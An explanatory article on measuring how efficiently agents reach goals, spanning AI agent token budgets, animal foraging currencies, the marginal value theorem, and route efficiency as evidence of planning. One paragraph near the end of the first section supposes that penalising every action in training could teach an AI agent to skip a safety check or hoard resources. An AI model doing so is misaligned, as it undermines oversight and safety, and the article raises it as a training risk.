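# Measuring how efficiently agents pursue goals, and not only whether they succeed

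## What is the difference between reaching a goal and pursuing it efficiently?

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a bird looking for seeds, a chess player, a robot vacuum cleaner or a language model that operates a web browser. People usually judge agents by their success rate, the share of tasks on which they reach the goal. Efficiency relates that success to the moves, time, energy or money the agent used. Ecologists have long measured how efficiently animals search for food. AI researchers now do something similar with software, partly because an agent that tries everything will often reach its goal eventually, so its success rate can match that of an agent that worked out what to do.

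Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn what to do from a numerical reward, which defines the goal. In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call an agent's way of behaving its "policy", which is roughly a mapping from the situations it perceives to the actions it takes. A policy may be a simple lookup table or involve a long search, and an observer who sees only the actions cannot always tell which. The budget is the number of actions, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), seconds or dollars that an agent may use on a task.

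### A lock with 1,000 codes

A lock has three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 possible codes, all equally likely. One agent tries the codes in order and never repeats any. The right code is equally likely to come up on any try from the first to the thousandth, so the agent needs (1 + 1,000)/2 = 500.5 tries on average. Another agent has deduced two of the digits from a clue, which leaves ten possible codes, so it needs (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 tries on average.

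With 1,000 tries, the agent that goes through the codes in order and the agent with the clue both open the lock every time, so their scores of 100% don't show that one of them worked something out. With ten tries, the first agent succeeds 1% of the time and the second still succeeds every time. A third agent with no memory is also a useful comparison, since it picks a code at random on every try and may repeat a wrong one.

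| Tries allowed | Random, may repeat | In order, no repeats | Two digits deduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |

Each column is a success-budget curve, which plots the share of tasks solved against the budget allowed. A test that allows only ten tries barely separates the forgetful agent from the methodical one, and a test that allows 1,000 doesn't separate the methodical agent from the one with the clue. The full curve shows both differences. It also gives the average number of tries. If S(b) is the share solved within b tries, an agent makes try number b + 1 only when its first b tries have failed, which happens with probability 1 − S(b). Adding up 1 − S(b) for b = 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore gives the average, which is the area above the curve. For the lock, the sums are 500.5 for the methodical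 agent and 5.5 for the one with the clue, as expected. If an agent never solves some of its tasks, the sum grows without limit, so reporting an average requires first deciding how to count a failure.

Which agent scores higher can depend on how many steps each is allowed. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people and AI agents on questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents, giving both the same search tool. After a single query, people answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 12%. Given more steps, both ended at about 82%. Gemini 3 Pro also finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but trailed it when the limit was three steps or fewer.

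Stopping early can also hide abilities altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models with very large token budgets on cybersecurity and other tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. With a smaller budget, those tasks would have seemed beyond the models. AISI's earlier *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On the lock, by contrast, doubling the budget doubles the methodical agent's chances. The slower growth in AISI's tests probably comes from the mix of tasks, since AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, and each larger budget is enough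 for another group of them. Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

There are two ways to draw such a curve, and they can give different results. A tester can run the agent once with a high limit and record when it succeeds, which produces a curve that can only rise. Or the tester can run the agent afresh under each limit. *PACE* (2026), a study of AI planning for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, did this with ten limits on thinking, from 30 to 2,400 tokens. Success rose to 14% at the highest limit but dipped at 450 and 900 tokens. Those limits may have cut the model off partway through a decisive step in its reasoning. But with 100 runs per limit and success rates around 10%, chance alone can easily move a result by three points.

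### Planning, trial and what lies between

Planning is one possible explanation for a gap like the one between 500.5 tries and 5.5. It means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. To plan, an agent needs a model, which is anything it can use to infer how its environment will respond. Trial and error means finding what works by acting and observing the result, without predicting it first. Sutton and Barto describe this kind of learning as "almost the opposite of planning". Brute force means making many trials with little or no use of what earlier ones revealed. The random agent at the lock ignores its earlier trials, and the methodical one uses them only to rule out codes that failed.

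Trial and error can be much better than brute force without involving planning. Suppose the lock is badly made, so each dial clicks at its correct digit. An agent that turns one dial at a time and listens needs at most 30 settings. It only has to notice each click and stop, without looking ahead.

Heuristics and memorised habits lie between planning and blind trial. A heuristic is a simple rule that often gives good results without looking ahead, such as "go to the nearest unvisited site" or, for the lock, "try 000 and 123 first". A habit is a stored response to a familiar situation. An agent that opened this lock yesterday and repeats the code today does no planning, yet it needs only one try, fewer than the agent with the clue.

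Animals and machines are usually thought to have both habits and plans because each makes up for a weakness in the other. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) describes habits as stored values that an agent looks up. This takes little computation, but the values don't change until the agent experiences the consequences of a change. A habit of entering a lock's code, for example, fails as soon as the owner picks a new one. Planning takes more computation but can adapt much faster. It is also rarely complete. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) points out that even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line of a chess game to its end. Real planners look some way ahead and then use a method that needs less computation. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a master chess player anticipates replies and counter-replies but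 also judges positions by intuition.

### What an agent can spend

The lock example counted tries, which is only one way to measure efficiency. The main measures are the actions, computation, time and money an agent uses, and the danger it is exposed to. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, note that researchers may judge a plan by the distance, time, energy or risk it involves. For AI agents, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish an internal budget, mainly the tokens the model generates, from an external budget for what its actions use up in the world, such as money, weeks or warehouse space.

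Even within software, the choice of unit matters. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) measures the budget in three ways: model turns, calls to outside programs, and tokens. An agent can reason for as long as it likes without using up more of a turn limit, but every sentence of reasoning counts toward a token limit.

An agent can therefore use less of one resource by using more of another. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) gives an early and clear example. A program called Dyna had to find its way through a maze on a six-by-nine grid, starting with no knowledge of the layout. As it moved, it learned a model of the maze, and after each real step it took 0, 10 or 100 imaginary steps inside that model. With no imaginary steps, it learned purely by trial and error,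 and halfway through its second trip it had learned only the last step before the goal. With 100, it had worked out a good part of the route by then, and by the fourth trip it had generally found the shortest path. The version with 100 imaginary steps looks far better if only real steps are counted, but a count of computation would include the imaginary steps too and might well rank the versions differently.

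People sometimes make extra moves to save mental work. Kirsh and Maglio studied players of Tetris, the video game in which falling shapes must fit together. Players rotated the shapes more often than they needed to, and sometimes moved one sideways and then back again. The extra moves don't improve the position on the board, but Kirsh and Maglio argue that they replace slower and less reliable mental calculation. Scoring players by their number of moves would penalize them for moves that help them play well.

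An AI agent with a fixed number of tokens also has to choose between thinking longer and taking more steps. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this choice on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Prompting the agent to check again and carry on whenever it signalled that it had finished raised its success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Using the same amount of computation to think longer, or to sample several candidate actions at each step, raised it by less than three percentage points. They argue that an extra step brings new information, whereas extra thought only reorganises what the agent already has. The gain is modest evidence, at about three tasks out of 62, but the reasoning applies wherever the agent cannot see everything it needs from the start. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes the corresponding failure in reasoning models,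 which tended to rely more on their internal simulations than on signals from the environment.

When efficiency is measured in money, brute force can win. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that on competitive programming problems, many independent attempts often matched or beat an interactive agent at a fraction of the price. For example, if a solver costs ten cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, $1.50 buys 15 attempts. The probability that they all fail is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21%, so at least one succeeds about 79% of the time. An agent that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time would do worse for the same money. In general, the most cost-effective solver is the one with the lowest log(1 − p)/c, where p is its probability of success and c is its cost per attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and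 that somebody can recognise a correct answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed also using money to compare agents with people, by finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective.

Giving up early can also make an agent fail at tasks it would have completed. When Lin and colleagues stopped agents as soon as they predicted that a task was impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

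Danger differs from the other things an efficient agent limits because one mistake may be fatal. A prey animal that learns by trial which routes are safe may not survive to use what it learns. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020) uses simulations to compare prey that act from habit with prey that imagine future states before they move. Imagining takes much more computation, but it lets prey respond flexibly to circumstances they have never met, such as those a moving predator creates.

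### Two questions about efficiency

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, considers the number of actions an agent needs to be a clear signal of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) argues that random agents may eventually finish a level of an unfamiliar game but take far more actions than people do, though it concedes that brute force could beat some of its early games. Researchers who study animals tend to be warier of inferring planning from efficient behaviour. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) lists several other sources of behaviour that looks planned, including trial-and-error learning, repetition of past actions, and working memory.

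The difference matters for safety because an agent that plans can reach a goal in situations where trial and error would fail. A cash machine that keeps a card after three wrong codes stops someone who is guessing, but not someone who has deduced the code, and any safeguard that relies on limiting attempts has the same weakness. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (2019) notes that an agent with a model of its environment can also adapt to a new goal without more trial and error. Planning does not guarantee that an agent will adapt, however. When Sutton blocked a path that Dyna had learned, two versions of the program found the way round, but a third, which took just as many imaginary steps, still got almost no reward.

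An efficiency score changes an agent when researchers use it as a reward in training, and not only for measurement, because reward is, in Sutton and Barto's account, the main basis for changing a policy. For example, *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small language models on mathematics problems under a fixed token cap. The training improved accuracy within the cap but reduced what the models could later gain from a larger budget. A penalty on every action could likewise teach an agent to skip a safety check that takes an extra step, or to collect resources early because they let it finish later tasks in fewer actions.

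## How do ecologists measure foraging efficiency?

Ecologists score a foraging animal by dividing what it gains by what it spends. Depending on the question, they may measure the energy it gains per second, the energy it gains per joule spent, or the food items it finds per metre travelled. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two animals.

The measurement of foraging efficiency grew out of optimal foraging theory, which began in 1966 with two papers in *American Naturalist*, one by J. M. Emlen and one by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965". MacArthur and Pianka's model compares what a forager gains by feeding with the effort feeding takes. A forager that finds inferior food should pass it up only if it is likely to find something better in the time it would take to catch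 and eat the inferior food.

Suppose a large seed gives a bird 20 joules (J) and a small one 6 J, and each takes 5 seconds to open. If the bird finds a large seed after every 5 seconds of searching, a diet of large seeds alone gives 20/(5 + 5) = 2 J per second. A small seed gives 6/5 = 1.2 J per second while the bird is opening it, so stopping for one lowers the average. If large seeds take 20 seconds to find, the large-seed diet gives 20/(20 + 5) = 0.8 J per second, and the bird gains energy faster by eating small seeds too. Diets should therefore be broader when food is scarce than when it is plentiful. Pianka considers this prediction exceedingly robust.

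*Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977), a review, sorted most foraging models into four problems: which foods to eat, which kinds of patch to feed in, how long to stay in each patch, and how to move. All the models assume that an animal's fitness, its success in surviving and reproducing, depends on how efficiently it forages. Ecologists measure that efficiency in a "currency", usually energy, and assume that natural selection has produced animals that maximise it. The animal need not calculate anything, because selection could have given it a heuristic that works in the places where its ancestors lived.

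### Energy per second or energy per joule

The two best-studied currencies are the net rate, (E − C)/T, and the efficiency ratio, E/C, where E is the energy a forager gains, C is the energy it spends and T is the time it takes. Some researchers use (E − C)/C for the ratio, which lowers every score by 1 and doesn't change rankings. The net rate and the ratio can rank two ways of feeding differently.

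| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | 10 J | 30 J |
| Energy spent | 1 J | 10 J |
| Time | 10 s | 10 s |
| Net rate | 0.9 J/s | 2 J/s |
| Efficiency ratio | 10 | 3 |
| Net gain in 1,000 s | 900 J | 2,000 J |
| Net gain from spending 100 J | 900 J | 200 J |

The last two rows show when each currency makes sense. An animal short of time should choose B, but one that can do only a limited amount of work before it wears out should choose A, even though A brings in food less than half as fast.

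Honeybees may be in the second position. They carry nectar home in an expandable pouch called the crop, and they often leave with it partly empty even though the flowers still have nectar. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, proposed that the load's weight explains this. They estimated that each milligram of nectar increases the energy needed to fly by about 1%, so the bee uses more energy for each flower than for the one before. They trained 12 bees to drink from three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, refilled the flowers after every visit, and varied the flight time between flowers from about 4 seconds to 50.

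With 20 seconds between flowers, a bee that maximised its net rate would visit 55 flowers, enough to roughly fill its crop, while one that maximised the ratio would go home after 19. The loads of the 12 bees did not differ significantly from the ratio's predictions but clearly differed from those of the net rate. The ratio still fitted better when the researchers doubled or halved their estimates of the bees' energy use. Their explanation is that a worker's ability to fly deteriorates the more it flies, so energy spent in flight uses up part of its working life.

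Later measurements cast doubt on that explanation. Moffatt, in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, found that bees carrying the same weight used more energy when the feeder gave syrup faster. Energy use seemed to depend on how rewarding the food source was rather than on the load, which contradicts the main premise of the 1985 model. Moffatt suggests that bees cut their trips short to exchange information at the hive.

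Honeybees may also change currency depending on how fast food flows. In *Honeybee economics*, Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) recorded the heat production, body temperature and crop loads of 22 bees at an artificial flower. A warm bee can drink faster, but keeping warm uses energy. When syrup flowed freely, bees in the shade kept producing heat at a high rate even as the air warmed, which shortened their visits and raised their net rate. When the researchers restricted the flow to 15 microlitres a minute, extra warmth could do little to speed up drinking, and the bees produced less heat as the air warmed. The researchers interpret this as a switch from maximising the net rate to maximising efficiency.

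The evidence for a switch is weaker than it looks, though. If the flower limits how fast a bee can drink, spending less energy raises both the net rate and the ratio, so a bee that always maximised its net rate would also save heat. The same experiments did not confirm that leaving the crop partly empty improves efficiency. With free-flowing syrup, bees with fuller crops were more efficient. However, these measurements covered only the bees' time at the feeder, not the flight home, when the load's weight should matter.

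An earlier experiment shows that a small difference in energy use can change the ratio greatly. In *Energetic Optimisation of Foraging Honeybees* (2014), the same two researchers gave bees a richer syrup. At an air temperature of 35°C, a bee used about 2.4 J per visit to the feeder in the shade and 0.6 J in the sun, and gained several hundred joules either way. The ratio was almost five times as high in the sun (961 against 197), although the net gain was less than a fifth larger.

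Ecologists long believed that bumblebees maximised their net rate. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* (Charlton and Houston, 2010) re-examined four studies that had supported this belief and found that the ratio explained the results equally well. In one study, bees moved up foxglove stems, where the higher flowers hold less nectar. Leaving after the fourth flower would have maximised the net rate, and leaving after the fifth would have maximised the ratio. The bees left after 4.55 flowers on average. Another study compared the bees' movements between flowers with a set of simple rules. Four of the rules, including visiting every flower in order, gave the same net rate and the same ratio as the bees' own movements.

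It took a specially designed experiment to separate the ratio of energy gained to energy used from the net rate of energy gain. In *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics* (2023), Pattrick, Symington and colleagues offered 36 bumblebees a choice between horizontal flowers, on which they could land, and slippery vertical ones, at which they had to hover. Hovering increased the time per visit by about half, from 14.3 to 21.2 seconds, but increased the energy used about thirteenfold, from 0.13 to 1.72 J. It therefore lowers the ratio far more than it lowers the net rate.

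When the vertical flowers held 50% sugar and the horizontal ones 35%, most of the bees moved to the horizontal flowers, which was the better choice by both net rate and ratio. When the horizontal flowers held only 20%, the bees stayed with the vertical ones for about 99% of their drinks, although moving would have improved their ratio without significantly changing their net rate. This is good evidence that the bees were not maximizing the ratio. It is weaker evidence that they were maximizing net rate, because bees doing so would have had no reason to move but no strong reason to stay, and there were only 12 bees in each group.

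### When to leave a patch

A currency defines what counts as doing well, so ecologists can use it to work out which behaviour would do best. The best-known result is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It applies to food that comes in patches, such as berry bushes, where an animal finds food more slowly the longer it stays. An animal that leaves each patch too early spends most of its time travelling, while one that leaves too late spends most of its time picking over what is left.

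Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give a formal statement. Let F(t) be the net energy an animal has gained after t seconds in a patch, and let T now stand for the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, each cycle of travelling and feeding takes T + t seconds, so the long-term rate of gain is

R(t) = F(t)/(T + t).

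This rate peaks where its derivative is zero. By the quotient rule, that happens when F′(t)(T + t) − F(t) = 0, or

F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t).

The left side is the patch's current yield, and the right side is the average yield over the whole cycle, including travel. The animal should leave when the current yield has dropped to that average, because staying longer raises the average before that point and lowers it afterwards.

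For example, suppose a patch holds 100 J and F(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.1t)). The current yield is then F′(t) = 10e^(−0.1t), and the condition simplifies to

e^(−0.1t)(T + t + 10) = 10.

There is no simple formula for the best t, but trial and error finds it quickly. The best stay is about 11.5 seconds when travel takes 10 seconds, and about 17.5 seconds when travel takes 30. The last column of the table shows what an animal would gain if it ignored travel time and always stayed for 14 seconds.

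| Travel time | Best stay | Energy per patch | Best long-term rate | Rate with a fixed 14 s stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 11.5 s | 68 J | 3.18 J/s | 3.14 J/s |
| 30 s | 17.5 s | 83 J | 1.74 J/s | 1.71 J/s |

An animal that follows the fixed rule, leaving after a set time, collects more than 98% of the maximum in both habitats. An efficiency score would therefore barely distinguish it from an animal that adjusts to its surroundings. The length of the stay is much more informative, because an animal that adjusts should stay 50% longer when the travel time rises from 10 seconds to 30.

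An animal can adjust perfectly without planning. To follow the theorem, it only has to compare how fast it is finding food now with a running average of its past rate. It doesn't have to predict what it will find in the next patch, or where that patch is.

Doubling the food in every patch doesn't change how long the animal should stay, because the 100 J in the example cancels out of the theorem's condition. Calcagno and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all patches are alike and show that it generally fails when they differ. In a mixed habitat, the animal should leave every patch it uses at the same current yield, and it may do best to skip the poorest patches. Experimenters have often tested the theorem by checking whether animals stay longer when patches are richer, but the theorem doesn't always imply that they should.

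Animals generally adjust how long they stay in a patch in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* recounts an experiment by Richard Cowie in which great tits stayed longer in artificial trees when travel between them took longer, in the curved relationship that the marginal value theorem predicts. The rats in *Reward Maximization Assessed Using a Sequential Patch Depletion Task* also stayed longer when travel delays were longer, but they overstayed when the delay was short and left too early when it was long.

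Animals might produce such patterns by following simple rules. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, list three that ecologists have proposed: leave after a fixed number of food items, after a fixed time, or after a certain time without finding anything. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*, tested all three on eight mice that ran between two spouts of sugar water. Each spout gave less and less as the mouse drank. They varied how quickly the supply ran down and whether the track was one metre long or four.

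The mice stayed longer when the supply ran down slowly and, to a much smaller degree, when the track was long. A rule of leaving after a fixed time cannot explain either change, and a rule of leaving after a fixed number of rewards predicts longer stays when the supply runs down quickly. Yet the theorem predicted how long the mice stayed no better than a rule under which each mouse always stays for its own average time. Both had a typical error of 4.9 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed-time rule, because Webb and colleagues fitted it to each mouse but based the theorem's predictions only on the true conditions of the task. The theorem's error arose mainly because the mice stayed too long when the supply ran down quickly. When the researchers replaced the true conditions with the values that best matched the behaviour, as if each mouse had a mistaken but stable idea of its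 environment, the error fell to 4.1 seconds.

### Food found per distance travelled

The marginal value theorem assumes that the animal can get to the next patch, but many animals have to search for it. In those cases, researchers usually measure efficiency as the number of targets found per unit of distance. *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues, 2023) uses targets found per unit of time, which is equivalent for a searcher that moves at constant speed.

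Much of the research concerns a kind of random movement called a Lévy walk. The searcher repeatedly picks a random direction and moves in a straight line. The probability of a step of length l is proportional to l^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. Most steps are short, but very long ones are far more common than in ordinary random motion. If μ = 2 and the shortest step is one metre, one step in ten is longer than 10 metres and one in a hundred is longer than 100. If step lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 metres, as in a simple model of ordinary random motion, only about one in 22,000 would exceed 100 metres. A Lévy walker therefore searches one small area closely, then moves far away to search another.

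In 1996 Gandhi Viswanathan and colleagues reported that albatrosses fly in this pattern. Three years later they argued on theoretical grounds that the pattern is the best way to search blindly for food in sparse patches that quickly regrow. *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* (Sims, Humphries and colleagues, 2019) puts the theoretical optimum at a μ of about 2. If the theory is right, natural selection should favour Lévy walks in animals that have no information about where their food is.

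The albatross data turned out to be wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Random Search Wired Into Animals May Help Them Hunt*, researchers had measured flight times with sensors on the birds' legs, counting dry periods as flight. But the sensors also stayed dry while birds sat on their nests, so some of the longest "flights" may have been nest visits. Viswanathan co-wrote the paper that exposed the error. Better data later revived the idea. In 2008 David Sims and colleagues found Lévy patterns in the dives of sharks and other marine predators, and in 2012 satellite tracking showed the same patterns in albatrosses over deep water but not over shallow water, where the birds may have more to see or smell.

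A Lévy pattern doesn't prove that an animal is searching at random. Some monkeys move this way because they remember where the fruit trees are, and the trees are spaced in a similar pattern. The physicist Andy Reynolds suspects that albatrosses are following drifting scents. To test whether an animal can generate the pattern without guidance, Sims and colleagues used fruit fly larvae whose brain and sense of touch could be switched off. With these switched off, the larvae still moved in approximate Lévy walks, with an average μ of 1.96. Larvae with intact nervous systems averaged about 1.5 at their normal temperature, but the comparison is not exact because blocking the brain required a much warmer arena.

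Simulations have also challenged the theory. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues simulated searches for scattered targets and compared Lévy walks with walks that mix two typical step lengths, one short and one long. In the two settings for which they give figures, the best Lévy walk was 85% and 88% as efficient as the best two-length walk. They also trained simple learning programs on the task. Each program received only the distance it had gone since it last turned or found a target, and chose whether to carry on or turn in a random direction. In all but one setting, the best trained program slightly outperformed every walk the researchers had designed, but the best possible strategy is still unknown.

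These results show that an animal can search efficiently without knowing where its food is, whichever random walk turns out to be best. A larva with its brain switched off is not planning a route. Even a searcher that outperforms a random one isn't necessarily planning, because it may just have a better mix of random steps.

Some randomness can help even an animal that remembers where food is. In *Modeling the mobility of living organisms in heterogeneous landscapes*, Boyer and Walsh (2010) simulated monkeys that remembered every fruit tree they had visited and could estimate how much ripe fruit it held. At each step, a monkey either went to the known tree with the most fruit for its distance or took a random step. The monkeys that mixed memory with random steps ate the most per distance travelled, because those that relied only on memory kept returning to the same trees and missed others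 in fruit. Regular travel routes also emerged, although the monkeys never planned beyond the next tree.

### Choosing the currency afterwards

A long-standing objection to this approach is that a researcher who picks the currency after watching the animal can make either choice look optimal. In the first table, an animal that chooses option A is maximising the ratio, and one that chooses option B is maximising the net rate. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a broader version of this complaint in the late 1970s, when they criticised biologists for treating every trait as a product of natural selection. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, their criticism prompted a lot of new work on foraging.

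Adjustable assumptions cause the same problem as adjustable currencies. In the worked example, an animal that stays for 17.5 seconds when the travel time is 10 seconds is staying too long. But its stay would be optimal if it believed that patches run down about half as fast as they do, and some belief would make any length of stay optimal. The improved fit to the mice in Webb and colleagues' study therefore shows that the mice made consistent mistakes, but it cannot show that they were trying to maximise anything.

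*Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) acknowledges that it is open to this criticism, because the researchers came up with the limited-flight explanation only after seeing the results. They therefore tested the same two currencies on data they had not used to choose between them. The biologist Josué Núñez had measured how much nectar honeybees collected at distances of 100 to 2,000 metres from the hive. Both currencies correctly predicted larger loads for longer trips and faster-flowing food. However, the net rate matched the actual amounts only if carrying a load used more energy than the researchers thought physically possible, while the ratio fitted with a plausible amount. The ratio did wrongly predict that bees would fill their crops at high flow rates even on short trips.

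A stronger reply is to find a situation in which the currencies predict different behaviour and observe what the animal does. Charlton and Houston suggest changing the energy content of the food. Doubling it everywhere doubles the ratio for every option, so the option with the highest ratio stays the same, but the option with the highest net rate may change. The slippery flowers provided a test of this kind, and the ratio failed it. Kacelnik and colleagues regard rejecting a currency as clear progress but point out that surviving a test does not prove a currency right.

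## Can an efficient route show that an animal planned it?

Field researchers often see an animal walk almost straight to food it could not see when it set out. They would like to conclude that it knew where it was going, and perhaps planned the trip. To measure how direct a trip was, they divide the straight-line distance from start to finish by the distance the animal walked. A straight trip scores 1, and an animal that walks 2.5 km to reach a tree 2 km away scores 0.8.

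In *Rapid updating of ecological information in wild Guinea baboons*, Ohrndorf, Mundry and colleagues (2026) calculated this linearity index for 530 trips that baboons in Senegal made to an area full of Natal orange trees, whose fruit ripens between January and March. The average was 0.89. According to their statistical model, the index was about 0.90 when the fruit was in season and 0.88 when it wasn't. During the fruit season, the baboons also walked 14% faster and left their sleeping sites about 41 minutes earlier.

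The index depends on how often researchers record an animal's position, because they miss any bends between one record and the next. Ohrndorf and colleagues recorded a position every 30 minutes, and earlier work on the same baboons suggests that this misses about a quarter of the distance walked. Correcting for this would lower an index of 0.89 to about 0.67. The comparison between seasons is more reliable, since the same error affects both. The baboons almost stopped visiting in the month after a bushfire destroyed the fruit, and Ohrndorf and colleagues give this more weight than straight travel, which they don't treat as proof that the baboons had a goal in mind.

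### Straight travel without a plan

An animal may walk straight to food or water because it can detect a cue from far away. Janmaat, de Guinea and colleagues (2021), in *Using natural travel paths to infer and compare primate cognition*, give several examples. Tall trees may mark a small waterhole, hornbills may fly and call on their way to ripe fruit, and a whole tree of ripe fruit may give off a scent that monkeys can follow. Terrain also affects the route, since cliffs, slopes and thick vegetation make some directions much easier than others.

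Even an animal that knows nothing about its surroundings benefits from walking straight, because it avoids searching the same ground twice. Suppose a monkey picks a direction at random, walks straight for 800 metres, comes across a fig tree and stops to eat. A researcher who measures the route from the start to the tree will record a perfectly straight trip to the figs, even though the monkey wasn't heading for them. The long straight steps of a Lévy walk can also make unplanned movement look planned.

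An efficient route may also come from habit. De Guinea, Estrada and colleagues note that following habitual routes is the navigation strategy researchers report most often in wild animals. An animal on a familiar route only has to remember what to do at each junction, and the route may still be short.

Janmaat and colleagues propose checking whether trips between the same two places become straighter as the animal gains experience. Scent and terrain should straighten the first trip as much as the tenth, so an improvement suggests that the animal has learned something. They also suggest a null model, a simulated agent that lacks the ability in question. This one takes steps and turns of the same sizes as the real animal's, but at random, and steep slopes hinder it in the same way. If the real animals' routes are more efficient than the simulated ones, the animals probably aren't wandering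 at random, though they might still be following habits.

### Choosing the order of visits

Researchers can test for planning more directly by placing food at several sites and recording the order in which an animal visits them. This resembles the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route that visits every site and returns to the start, though most experiments with monkeys leave out the return trip. Four sites can be visited in 24 orders, six in 720 and ten in more than 3.6 million. If the animal can see every site or already knows where they all are, the remaining difficulty is choosing the order.

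The simplest null model visits the sites in random order. A more demanding one follows the nearest-neighbour rule and always goes to the closest unvisited site. A third follows the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the outermost sites, and fits in each inner site where the detour adds the least distance. A fourth starts with poor routes and gradually learns to repeat the better ones.

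How useful these comparisons are depends on where the sites are. Suppose four fruit trees stand in a row and a monkey starts at tree A. Tree B is 6 metres to the west, C is 5 metres to the east and D is 15 metres to the east. The table gives the length of every possible route, first for this layout and then with B only 4 metres to the west.

| Route | B is 6 m west | B is 4 m west |
|---|---|---|
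| A, B, C, D | 27 m | 23 m |
| A, B, D, C | 37 m | 33 m |
| A, C, B, D | 37 m | 33 m |
| A, C, D, B | 36 m | 34 m |
| A, D, B, C | 47 m | 43 m |
| A, D, C, B | 36 m | 34 m |
| Average (random order) | 36.7 m | 33.3 m |

When B is 6 metres away, the nearest-neighbour rule leads the monkey to C first. D is then 10 metres away and B is 11, so it continues to D and then walks 21 metres back to B. This 36-metre route is a third longer than the shortest one and hardly better than a random order. Looking two visits ahead doesn't help, because going to C and then D takes 15 metres, while going to B and then C takes 17. The monkey has to compare routes that cover all three visits to see that it should start with B.

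When B is 4 metres away, the nearest-neighbour rule gives the shortest route, 23 metres, 31% shorter than the random average. A monkey following this rule would get a perfect efficiency score without considering anything beyond the next tree. Beating a random order therefore rules out blind search, but only a layout where simple rules like this one don't give the shortest route can support a claim of planning.

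Even then, the result supports planning only against the heuristics the researcher has considered. A monkey that always went to the nearer end of the row and then walked to the other end would also find the 27-metre route.

Few layouts make the nearest-neighbour rule perform badly. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* (Gallistel and Cramer, 1996) notes that with up to six sites the rule usually finds the shortest route, and that when it doesn't, its route is rarely more than 25% longer. Looking a few steps ahead may not be an improvement. *Multi-Step Routes of Capuchin Monkeys in a Laser Pointer Traveling Salesman Task* (Howard and Fragaszy, 2014) cites a 1983 analysis in which looking one step ahead did better than looking a few steps ahead when the forager visited every site.

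### Layouts on which simple rules work

Several experiments have used layouts where an efficient route is weak evidence of planning. In *Choosing the best way*, Xavier, Abreu and colleagues (2024) studied wild marmosets, which are small monkeys, in the dry scrub of north-eastern Brazil. The researchers put banana on four platforms, A to D, meant to be too far apart for the marmosets to see one from another. A and B were 36 metres apart, B and C 30 metres, and C and D 36 metres. The two ends, A and D, were 70 metres apart.

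The six observed marmosets made 75 trips, and followed routes consistent with heuristics more often than chance would predict. Only 13 trips included all four platforms. On 12 of those, the marmoset started at one end and visited the platforms in order, a route of 102 metres. A marmoset that started at an end and visited the other platforms at random would take that route one time in six. But that route is both the shortest one and the one a marmoset would follow by always going to the nearest unvisited platform, so it cannot show whether the marmosets looked ahead.

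Xavier and colleagues also put more food on the end platforms than on the middle ones. The marmosets took routes that were best only by food per metre on 4 of 31 trips, less often than chance would predict. The researchers acknowledge that their layout could not properly distinguish between the possible strategies.

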